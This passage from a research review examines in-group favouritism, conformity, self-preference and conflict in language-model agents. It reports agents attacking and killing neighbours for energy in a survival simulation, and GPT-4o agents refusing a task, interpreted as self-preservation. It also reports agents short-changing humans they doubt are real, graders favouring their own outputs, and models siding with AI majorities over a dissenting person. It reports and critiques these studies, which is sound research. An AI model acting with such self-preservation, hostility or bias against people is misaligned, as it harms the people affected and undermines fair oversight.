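The last column shows cases where an individual's record conflicts with the group's. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. Those four may give more weight to the group, or they may be worse at finding the relevant gifts in a long log. When Chen made the labels visible, GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.62 points to favouring the insider by about 0.5.

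### Two models that looked impartial

GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in live play but favoured insiders by 5.61 points after seeing a scripted history of partisan choices. Chen's explanation is that Astra opened every live game with an even split and, because every agent in those societies ran on Astra, none had partisan behaviour to copy. Astra's favouritism was 0.23 points when the log showed only its own scripted partisan choices, and 4.96 points when it showed only those of other agents.

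An operator who tested Astra among copies of itself would therefore conclude that it was impartial. The scripted results suggest that Astra might not stay impartial among partisan agents, but Chen did not report live games between different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it responded unevenly to the scripts. It favoured the outsider by 3.23 points when its own group favoured the other side, but favoured the insider by only 0.83 when each group favoured itself. If Opus were simply copying, the two figures should be about the same size. It wasn't simply returning favours either, because it rewarded a generous outsider much more than generous insiders. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, though here too it may only have recognised a test of bias.

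### Copying the group or repaying it

Chen concludes that these agents show favouritism because they conform. They copy what they have seen their group do, use the group label to treat strangers the same way, and make exceptions for individuals with a different record.

Other research supports part of this account. In the group discussions of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a dissenting private belief conformed on average only 3.2 percentage points less when the prompt left out the statement that others seemed supportive. The agents were therefore mostly responding to what they saw in the conversation. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public, as people do when they want a group's approval.

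But the agents in Chen's societies could also have been repaying favours. About two thirds of the entries in an agent's log are gifts to that agent. When insiders favour their own group, the agent sees partisan behaviour and also benefits from it, and when they favour the other group, it loses out. In the first three columns of the table, an agent that repaid each individual would therefore produce much the same results as one that conformed to its group. In the fourth column, where repayment and conformity conflict, the stronger models repaid the individual.

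Repayment can't fully explain the favouritism, because agents also favoured newcomers who had given them nothing. They may have expected better treatment from members of their own group, as Yamagishi and Kiyonari proposed for people. Most models also favoured insiders by around 5 points when the log contained only their own past choices. This can't be repayment or conformity, because the log contained no one else's choices to repay or copy. The agents may have been continuing their own pattern. A clearer test would show agents only gifts between other agents, so that they had nothing to repay and no choices of their own to continue.

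*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers often treat converging behaviour as proof of a social norm, although norms also involve shared expectations. Chen's scripts vary what the group does but don't specify what it approves of.

Conformity can also accompany loyalty. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 experiment in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 58 percent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from an opposing one. An experimenter could test whether agents are equally selective by having an agent's own group and an opposing group behave differently and seeing which one the agent copies.

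### Betrayal and repair

Chen then tested the account on events it had not been built to explain. After ten live rounds, Chen added five scripted rounds in which two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group on a scale from 1 to 7. The in-group rating minus the out-group rating fell by 3 to 9 points on all fifteen OpenAI models.

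With 12 models, agents also gave much less to insiders other than the two attackers. Betrayed agents mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. They would look selfish to someone who saw only those choices, but most of the same models had kept fewer than 3 points before the betrayal.

Chen compared four ways of continuing after the betrayal. GPT-5.6 Terra's results show the typical order:

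| What followed | Identification just after the betrayal | Identification 15 rounds later | Points favouring insiders 15 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| The attackers apologised | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| The attackers returned the points | −1.3 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group reprimanded the attackers | −1.2 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

The public reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models. Chen argues that conformity predicts this, because an agent learns from a reprimand what its group stands for. A simpler explanation is that the other members had gone along with the attack, and only the reprimand showed that they had changed sides. An agent deciding how much to give those members would then have good reason to treat them better, even if it had no tendency to conform.

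*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents, where no third agent can issue a reprimand. The two agents, both running on the same model, were told how their last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended and could then apologise and offer compensation before choosing again. When one agent had defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Mistral also apologised after being exploited and then defected, even when its partner cooperated. An agent's words can therefore poorly predict its next move, so the points in Chen's experiment are better evidence of repair than the ratings.

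The stronger models did not forgive their attackers in any of the four continuations, and at the end the victim still gave them about 0 of 10 points. By contrast, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found that current models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations. The results may differ because Chen's agents were victims, whereas a judge of reputations need not have been harmed.

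### Leaving the group

A tribe's members should accept some loss before they abandon it, so Chen gave agents a chance to leave. With only two groups, agents attacked by the other group almost never said they would leave, since leaving meant joining their attackers. Chen then added a neutral third group and let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to switch.

When nothing bad had happened, no agents on 13 models paid to leave their group. After betrayal by their own group, 92 to 100 percent paid to leave on 14 of 15 models. An attack by the other group gave agents no grievance against their own, and none of the GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave after one, but all of them paid to leave when they could. On several other strong models, 30 to 72 percent paid to leave. Most of those who left joined the neutral group, so the apparent loyalty was partly due to the lack of a better group to join.

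In another experiment, three groups started with very different amounts of public wealth, and every agent could change groups for free. With eight of the fifteen models, no agents moved, and with six others, at most 10 percent did. Chen concludes that agents will not leave an established group for a richer one.

That conclusion goes too far, because nobody had offered the agents anything to move. Agents who moved kept their own wealth but got no share of the richer group's. They could also expect little from their new group, since stronger models gave an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. With 11 of the 15 models, the poor group had gained more wealth than the rich one during the ten rounds. A purely self-interested agent might well have stayed. A better test would use increasing offers to switch groups, as in the earlier coalition example.

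When the richest other group invited them, all GPT-4o mini agents and 93 percent of GPT-4o agents switched groups, compared with at most 3 percent of agents on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and four other models. Agents on the three Claude models almost never accepted. The models whose agents stayed were generally those that showed the strongest favouritism after a shared history. Weaker models may have found the invitation more attractive, or they may have read it as an instruction.

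Chen also wrote future scenarios in which agents had already changed groups. Agents on 14 of the 15 models then favoured strangers with their new group's label over strangers with their old group's label. Agents on GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points, even though they usually still said they preferred their old group. Agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and o3, kept rewarding former companions who had been good to them.

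### A prediction that failed

Chen expected that if a member won a prize and shared it with the group, seeing this generosity would make agents more generous to the whole group. But gifts to group members who weren't involved changed by no more than 0.15 points on every model except the two smallest. Sharing did improve how agents treated the winner. GPT-5.6 Terra gave nothing to a winner who had cheated, but 5.6 points to one who had cheated and then shared the prize.

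A scandal similarly affected mainly the individual involved. On 14 of 15 models, a member caught cheating received nothing, while treatment of the rest of the group changed by less than a point. Suspicion can spread further in other settings. Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied teams in which one member sometimes gave wrong answers. After an early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on that member, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more. The agents in this study had to work out for themselves who had failed, so wider suspicion made more sense.

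Chen proposes that the prediction failed because one act changes a person's reputation, while agents learn a norm only from repeated behaviour. This explanation fits the finding that favouritism grows over several rounds, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result. Some models also could hardly become more generous to insiders, because they already gave them nearly everything. An experimenter could test the explanation on the other models by having several winners share their prizes over many rounds.

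## Whether models favour their own kind

Besides groups with meaningless names like Kappa and Tilon, AI agents belong to groups that differ in real ways. Two agents may run on the same model, on related models from one developer, or on unrelated models, and agents also deal with humans. If models favour their own kind, people could lose out whenever an agent chooses between a person and a machine.

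### Choosing text written by models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for such a preference without telling the models who wrote each description. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. They gave the models a list of each product's features, the full text of each paper, and only the title and year of each film. Each model then read a human-written and a model-written description of the same item and chose which to recommend.

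Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, also without knowing who had written the descriptions. They judged only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often models and people chose the model-written description:

| Item | Writer | Models' choices | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
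| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models might have preferred the AI-written text because it was better written. Laurito and colleagues argue that better writing should appeal to people too, so they count only the gap between the models' preference and people's as bias. That gap is 53 percentage points for product descriptions written by GPT-4, but it disappears for film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

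This reasoning assumes that quality can explain a model's preference only to the extent that people share it, which is doubtful. A model might give weight to useful details that a person skims past. Only six people judged each type of item, and none of them was buying anything. The film summaries may also have differed in content, because the models wrote them from memory. Quality could explain much of the models' preference for GPT-4's paper and film descriptions, which people also chose more than half the time. It is less likely to explain their preference for its product descriptions, because people preferred the human-written ones.

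Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this habit couldn't favour either writer, but it could make a preference look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first description 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written one in 90 percent of the remaining cases. It would then pick the model-written description 58 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). Some of the models' preferences may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

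Laurito and colleagues warn that people who can't afford a good model to write for them could lose sales or jobs. If agents start trading for themselves, they might also deal mostly with one another.

### Whether a model prefers its own text

Models that prefer model-written text could be favouring their own text or sharing a taste common to all models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used Laurito and colleagues' data to test which. Each of the five models had judged text by all five, giving 25 combinations of judge and writer for each type of item. Żatuchin compared the average for the five combinations in which a model judged its own text with the average for the other twenty. A writer whose text all the models like raises both averages equally, so any difference should come from models favouring themselves.

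The models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8 percent of the time, and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 percent of the time. The figures were 60.5 and 61.5 percent for papers, and 67.4 and 62.0 percent for films. Across all three types, the models' own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points over other models' text, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of deciding which model counted as each writer's "own", and 17 of them gave an advantage at least that large, so chance could easily have produced the result.

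An advantage of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of 3 points might not have. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, so most of the bias is a preference the models share. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, though the data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

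Earlier research had pointed to a narrower bias. Developers often use one model to grade the answers of others, and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that such graders favour their own summaries and can to some extent recognise them. After further training, models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. The paper uses "self" only to mean the same underlying model, and notes that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

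Later studies, which Żatuchin reviews, found a smaller and less consistent effect. Wataoka and colleagues showed that graders give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this preference can look like favouritism. In another study, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Yang and colleagues tested 20 graders on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers while nine marked them down.

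Some self-preference is also justified. Suppose a grader answers 80 percent of questions correctly, another model answers 60 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the grader is right on 32 percent of questions, and only the other model is right on 12 percent. A perfect judge would therefore pick the grader's answer in 73 percent of the cases where exactly one of them is right. A study that measured only how often the grader picked its own answer would wrongly count this preference as bias.

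The evidence that models favour related models is somewhat stronger. Awuni and colleagues, whom Żatuchin also cites, never let a model grade its own answers, and still found that graders gave models from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. However, models in the same family may write alike, so this too could be due to style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines self-preference in hiring, where applicants and employers may both use language models. Żatuchin lists it among studies in which the bias varied between models and was strongest in a few of the most advanced.

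### Whose wrong answer a model accepts

Style can't explain favouritism when all the parties write the same thing and only their stated identity differs. The experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* used this design with twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again with the answers of seven scripted participants, who all gave the same wrong letter. Without any labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the prompt named two groups:

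| Groups in the prompt | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed AI participants more than unlabelled ones, but the difference between AI systems and humans was the smallest of the three gaps. Arbitrary colours had the largest effect. If the models were loyal to other AI systems as such, one would expect whether a participant was an AI or a human to matter more than its colour.

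The evidence about model families is also ambiguous. Models switched more often when the majority came from their own family, but the increase was statistically significant only when one small model that conformed unusually often was excluded. The outsiders in that test were always GPT models, so the other models may have been less likely to follow GPT in particular.

The models followed majorities of outsiders significantly less than they followed unlabelled participants, except when the outsiders were human. Models may have learned in training to take what people tell them seriously. A simpler possibility is that they had assumed the unlabelled participants were human, so the "human" label would have added no information.

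In some trials, one participant gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. But when the majority came from the models' own group, an ally from the other group raised the models' conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 percent, on average over the three kinds of group. The increase was smallest when the ally was human, but it still suggests a risk when a person objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved. An agent deciding between them might side with the AI reviewers more readily than if the person had said nothing.

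Most of these effects disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. They then followed unlabelled majorities 6.7 percent of the time, their own group 8.1 percent and the other group 5.6 percent. Neither group's figure differed significantly from the unlabelled one. Labels may also have served as hints about who was reliable. When the prompt called the wrong majority "safety-aligned", the models followed it 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent when the prompt said it was not. That gap is larger than the one between AI systems and humans, and it did not depend on a shared group.

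### Dividing points with humans

A model could trust people's answers and still give people less when dividing something of value. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, agents running on GPT-4o mini chose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 1 favoured the insider most, option 7 was neutral, and option 13 favoured the outsider most.

When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was 4.7 if each point for the insider took two from the outsider, 4.2 if it took one, and 2.8 if it took half a point. The averages stayed near 7 when both recipients came from the same group, so agents favoured insiders at all three rates. This implies the strong favouritism or hostility described earlier.

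The bias disappeared when the experimenters told agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The averages became 6.7, 6.7 and 7.0, no different from choices between two members of the same group. But the bias returned when agents doubted that these humans were real. In the most extreme case, the average choice fell to 2.2, a stronger bias than any in the agents-only version. Whether an agent treats people fairly may therefore depend on whether it believes they are human, so operators would do better to verify who is human than to let the agent guess.

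These results don't show that agents side with AI systems against people. The prompt described each agent as a boarding-school pupil, so the insiders were both fellow pupils and fellow machines. It also told agents that their final outcome depended on how others divided points, so they may have expected insiders to favour them in return, as Yamagishi and Kiyonari proposed for people. The experiment used only one small model.

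In both experiments that stated identities, the models did not give people labelled as human the poor treatment they gave other outsiders. But human-written text did badly in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, which did not identify the writers. A person selling a product might therefore do better by stating that a person wrote the description, but these experiments did not test this.

### Playing against oneself

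Neither experiment shows how a model treats a partner it believes is itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied this with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could contribute points to a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. The experimenters told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second statement was false at first, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3-235B.

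Long and Teplica also told the models to pursue the collective good, to maximise their own payoff, or neither. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it thought it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction:

| Model | Collective, first version | Selfish, first version | Collective, second version | Selfish, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
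| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first version, models told to be selfish contributed more when they were also told they were playing against themselves, while models told to act collectively contributed less. Without either instruction, the opponent's name changed contributions by about half a point at most. The second version used different wording, named the opponent only at the start, and left out the request for reasoning. The large effects disappeared, so they may have depended on constant reminders of who the opponent was.

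Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction and Qwen3 with the selfish instruction each contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies of themselves. Llama 4 with the selfish instruction contributed less, and GPT-4o's results did not change significantly. If the models simply favoured their own copies, contributions would have risen more consistently.

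### The case for cooperating with a copy

A selfish agent might have a good reason to cooperate with a copy of itself, because the copy is likely to make the same choice. Suppose two copies play one round of Long and Teplica's two-player game, and each must contribute either all 10 of its points or none. If both contribute, each ends with 16 points. If neither does, each keeps 10. If only one contributes, it ends with 8 and the other with 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent gets 2 more points by keeping its points, whatever the other does.

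Let *p* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. The agent's expected payoffs are:

contributing: 16*p* + 8 × (1 − *p*) = 8 + 8*p*

keeping: 10*p* + 18 × (1 − *p*) = 18 − 8*p*

Contributing earns more on average when *p*, the chance that the copy makes the same choice, is above 0.625. If the copy is certain to match, contributing earns 16 points and keeping earns 10. If the choices are unrelated, *p* is one half, and keeping earns 14 points on average while contributing earns 12.

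Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. The agent can't change what the copy does, so it should keep its points. According to evidential decision theory, it should also consider what its choice indicates about the copy, so it should contribute. Two copies that follow the causal theory end with 10 points each, while two that follow the evidential theory end with 16.

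Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can act differently. The argument still holds, because the copies share the same tendency. If each independently contributes with probability *c*, each earns 10 + 6*c* points on average, which is highest when both always contribute. A developer who sets that tendency for both copies should therefore want them to contribute, whichever decision theory is right.

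The argument is weaker if the copies have different instructions, since a copy told to be selfish may not act like one told to serve the group. It also only partly fits Long and Teplica's results. It could explain why selfish models contributed more in the first version, but not why collective ones contributed less, since contributing served the group whatever the other player did. Long and Teplica suggest that the models were wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The models rarely mentioned playing themselves when they explained their choices, so there is little direct evidence that they considered whether those choices would match.

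### Separating the four explanations

Apparent favouritism towards other AI systems, or its absence towards humans, could have four causes. A model may prefer a familiar style, as most research on text suggests. It may have learned to defer to certain parties, especially humans, which would explain why agents stopped short-changing people. It may be loyal, giving extra weight to the payoffs of its own kind. Or it may cooperate with copies because it expects them to choose as it does.

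*LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests that models' loyalty to their own kind may be an imitation of human writing. In the sentence-completion study by Hu and colleagues, nearly all the base models, which had learned only to predict text, favoured their own group, but only some of the models with further training did. A habit learned from people, however, would favour whichever group the prompt made prominent, which could be a group called Blue as easily as AI.

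One experiment could separate the four. An agent plays a single round of the all-or-nothing game with a partner that first sends a short message. In the basic condition, the partner is an unrelated model, described truthfully, and it writes in its own style. The experimenter then changes one feature at a time:

| Change | Familiar style | Deference to humans | Loyalty to copies | Matching choices |
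|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the message in the agent's own style | contributes more | no change | no change | no change |
| Describe the partner as human | no change | contributes more | no change | no change |
| Describe the partner as a copy, with both choosing at once | no change | no change | contributes more | contributes more |
| Describe the partner as a copy, and reveal its choice first | no change | no change | contributes more | no change |

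The last row separates loyalty from matching because the agent already knows what the copy has done. Its own choice gives it no further information about the copy's, so the usual argument from matching no longer gives it a reason to contribute. A loyal agent still has one. Each point it contributes leaves it 0.2 points worse off and gives the copy 0.8, so it contributes if it values the copy's points at more than a quarter of its own. An agent might also contribute to repay a generous partner, so to isolate loyalty the experimenter would have to compare the copy with an unrelated model that had made the same choice.

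The agent also has to believe the descriptions. If it takes a familiar style as a sign that its partner is really a copy, rewriting the message would test loyalty and matching as well as taste. The experimenter could ask the agent afterwards whom it thought it had played, or use partners whose identity the agent can verify.

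## Simulated societies of interacting agents

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent one choice or a short series of choices. Some researchers instead put several agents in a shared world for dozens or hundreds of rounds, so that each agent's actions change the situation the others face. Lee and Chen used such worlds to study group labels. Other researchers have varied how scarce a resource is, whether agents have enemies or rivals, how many agents there are, and which models they run on.

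### Competing for limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave language models a version of the El Farol problem. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the capacity, the number of players and the demand in recent rounds. They were prompted to maximise their own score. The study covers 154 agents in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

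When four agents shared a system with a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. Agents that decided by coin flip would be expected to overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can behave "dumber", but they caution that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways.

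Coin-flipping is a misleading standard for agents with these instructions, because it keeps demand down without maximising anyone's score. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that makes a request gains a point half the time, and an agent that holds back gains one only an eighth of the time. Each agent therefore has a reason to request more often. This stops being true when all four make requests with a probability *p* at which both choices are equally good:

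*p*³ = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

The left side is the chance that all three others make requests, in which case holding back wins. The right side is the chance that at most one of them does, in which case requesting wins. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.65, which overloads the system in about 57 percent of rounds. Agents that pursued their own scores sensibly and independently would therefore do about as badly as the smaller models did, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

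A sentence or two in the prompt about an agent's personality mattered more than the size of its model. In groups of three with a capacity of one, all running on the larger models, agents described as cautious overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, compared with 70 percent for contrarians, 81 percent for agents that expected trends to continue, and 89 percent for optimists.

### Whether the three types are tribes

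Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort the agents by behaviour, and they call the three resulting types tribes:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request during an overload | Longest average wait for the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |

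The names are confusing, since the "Opportunistic" agents contributed most to overloads and the "Aggressive" ones were the best at getting served.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, defines a tribe as "a self-organised faction among AI-agents". The three types don't fit this definition. The agents didn't know who the other players were, and the algorithm pooled agents from separate runs, so many agents of the same type never met. The researchers also set the algorithm to find three groups, so the agents did not organise themselves into three. The prompts explain much of the difference between the types. Of the agents described as optimistic, 73 percent ended up Opportunistic, and 58 percent of those described as cautious ended up Conservative. Agents of the same type behaved alike, but nothing in the data suggests that they favoured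 one another.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the runs with four large-model agents, 19 of the 20 agents were Aggressive. With a capacity of two, an overload takes at least three requests. If these are the runs that overloaded 72.5 percent of the time, their agents must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. The average for all 42 Aggressive agents would then be above 23 percent even if the other 23 never contributed to an overload, yet Mori and Johnson report 20.6 percent. Either the two results come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

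Johnson's software created the factions in his own experiment. Seven agents ran on small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model received a list of recent demand figures, with no mention of a game, and predicted the next one. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had its own disposition to follow the forecast or do the opposite, as in one of the minority-game models described earlier.

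In the most elaborate version, the code also put agents into tribes. An agent gained or lost loyalty depending on how its tribe performed, and when its loyalty fell too low, it moved to the tribe closest to its own disposition. Within about 50 rounds, the agents usually formed two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. Johnson acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such agents would form groups without this code.

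The tribes were useful when the resource was scarce. At a capacity of two, they reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points compared with the same agents without tribes. Johnson argues that seven agents acting as a herd can swing demand between zero and seven, whereas smaller blocs limit the swings. When capacity was more than about half the number of agents, tribes made overloads slightly more common, because agents outside blocs spread their requests more evenly.

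Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" from scarcity. At a capacity of one, tribal agents that followed the forecast won 84.2 percent of rounds, although the system overloaded in 91.5 percent. An agent can win during an overload only by holding back, and the system stayed within capacity in just 8.5 percent of rounds, so these agents must have won at least 75.7 percent of all rounds by going without the resource. They succeeded mostly by predicting crowds and avoiding them rather than by hoarding.

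### Starving agents

An agent that missed out in these games lost only a point, whereas *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studied agents that died if they ran out of energy. The agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. Every step used energy, and agents could collect it, share it, reproduce or attack one another. The prompt gave them no goal but told them they could "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy, so they did not come up with the idea of violence themselves.

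When food was available and up to 60 agents lived together, only agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked, and the GPT-4o agents also shared a great deal. The harshest test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of these trials, but in 16.7 percent when Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

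The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each version. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations fit six trials exactly. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

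Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of their trials without the extra sentence. When the sentence was added, Pro attacked just as often and Flash never did. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six trials. The abstract links aggression to the strongest models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, because the attacks mostly stopped when the scenario was presented as a game. Imitation explains this result at least as well. Agents had the same need for energy in both versions, and only the kind of story changed. Human writing contains many stories of starving people turning on each other, so the leakage objection applies here too. The attacks also had little survival value. An agent that stood still would last 20 steps, and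 killing its neighbour would add at most another 20, with nothing to eat afterwards.

In another test, agents were instructed to fetch treasure. All of the GPT-4o agents complied when the path was safe, but only a third did when they had to cross poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents crossed it every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the GPT-4o result as self-preservation overriding the task. But a dead agent can't collect treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might also turn back. A better test would use a poison that kills an agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

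In the larger simulations, some agents gathered around two patches of food, and those near the same patch sometimes moved in the same direction. Masumori and Ikegami call these clusters distinct social groups or "cultures". The food explains why the agents were in two places, and moving together is weak evidence of a social group unless the agents also treat outsiders differently.

### Agents that feel threatened

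A second possible cause of conflict is the belief that another group is dangerous. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a virtual town of 25 agents, each with its own personality and daily plans. The agents, divided into two minimal groups, lived there for three simulated days.

Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, to people's safety and resources, from symbolic threats, to their values and traditions. Abdurahman and colleagues controlled both kinds of threat by repeatedly inserting statements into what the agents perceived and remembered. An agent might read "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or a similar sentence about a threat to its traditions. In the comparison conditions, the statements denied the threat.

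Both threats increased hostile acts towards the other group, but a realistic threat had about twice the effect of a symbolic one (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When agents already faced a physical threat, adding a threat to their traditions barely increased hostility. A symbolic threat seemed to increase hostility by making agents more biased towards their own group. A realistic threat also increased it directly. Hateful language did not predict later attacks.

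The prompt told the agents whether they felt threatened, and they acted accordingly, much as an actor would. Nothing that had happened in the town made them fear each other. The study also compared agents told that they felt threatened with agents told that they didn't, so it doesn't show how hostile they would have been without either statement. Abdurahman and colleagues chose models from the Mistral family because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the amount of conflict doesn't show how those popular models would behave.

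The finding on friendly contact is more interesting because nobody scripted it. When agents had peaceful dealings with the other group, hostility was lower in the following hour, even though the threatening statements continued. But the researchers did not assign contact at random, so agents with gentler personalities may have been both more sociable and less hostile. The analysis did allow for some lasting differences between agents.

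In other versions of the town, one group had 80 percent of the agents. Most of the hostility then came from the majority, especially when the groups lived apart. This may be partly because the majority had four times as many members, since the difference in hostility between individual majority and minority agents was not statistically significant.

Abdurahman and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the average activations for peaceful responses from those for hostile ones, then added the difference to the model's activations as it responded to new encounters. Its average hostility rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding the patterns for threat had a much smaller effect. The experiment identifies an internal cause of hostile behaviour, which can't be found from a log of actions. But the researchers had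 found the pattern by instructing the model to be hostile, so it may represent playing a hostile character rather than wanting to hurt anyone.

### Competition between teams

Rivalry may make agents more cooperative within their own group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with two teams of three agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Agents got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got nothing. An agent could leave a match early and move on to its next opponent.

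The tournament had three versions, each of which Tonini and Galke ran five times with each of three small models. The table shows how often agents cooperated:

| Tournament | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams, everyone plays everyone | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams, matches only against the other team | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams, matches within and between teams | 32% | 43% | 55% |

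Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the last version, where they favoured teammates over opponents. Tonini and Galke conclude that rivalry and repeated meetings together promote cooperation, as a theory about human evolution proposes. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it understood the game less well than the other two models.

The instructions changed along with the tournament, which can explain the result without any effect of rivalry. Each agent was instructed to get the highest personal score when there were no teams, and the highest group score when there were. The last version with teams also included the personal goal. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 points to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Against an opponent, defecting always earns the team more. An agent that adds up its team's points will therefore look tribal,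 with an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 0 in the earlier utility formula.

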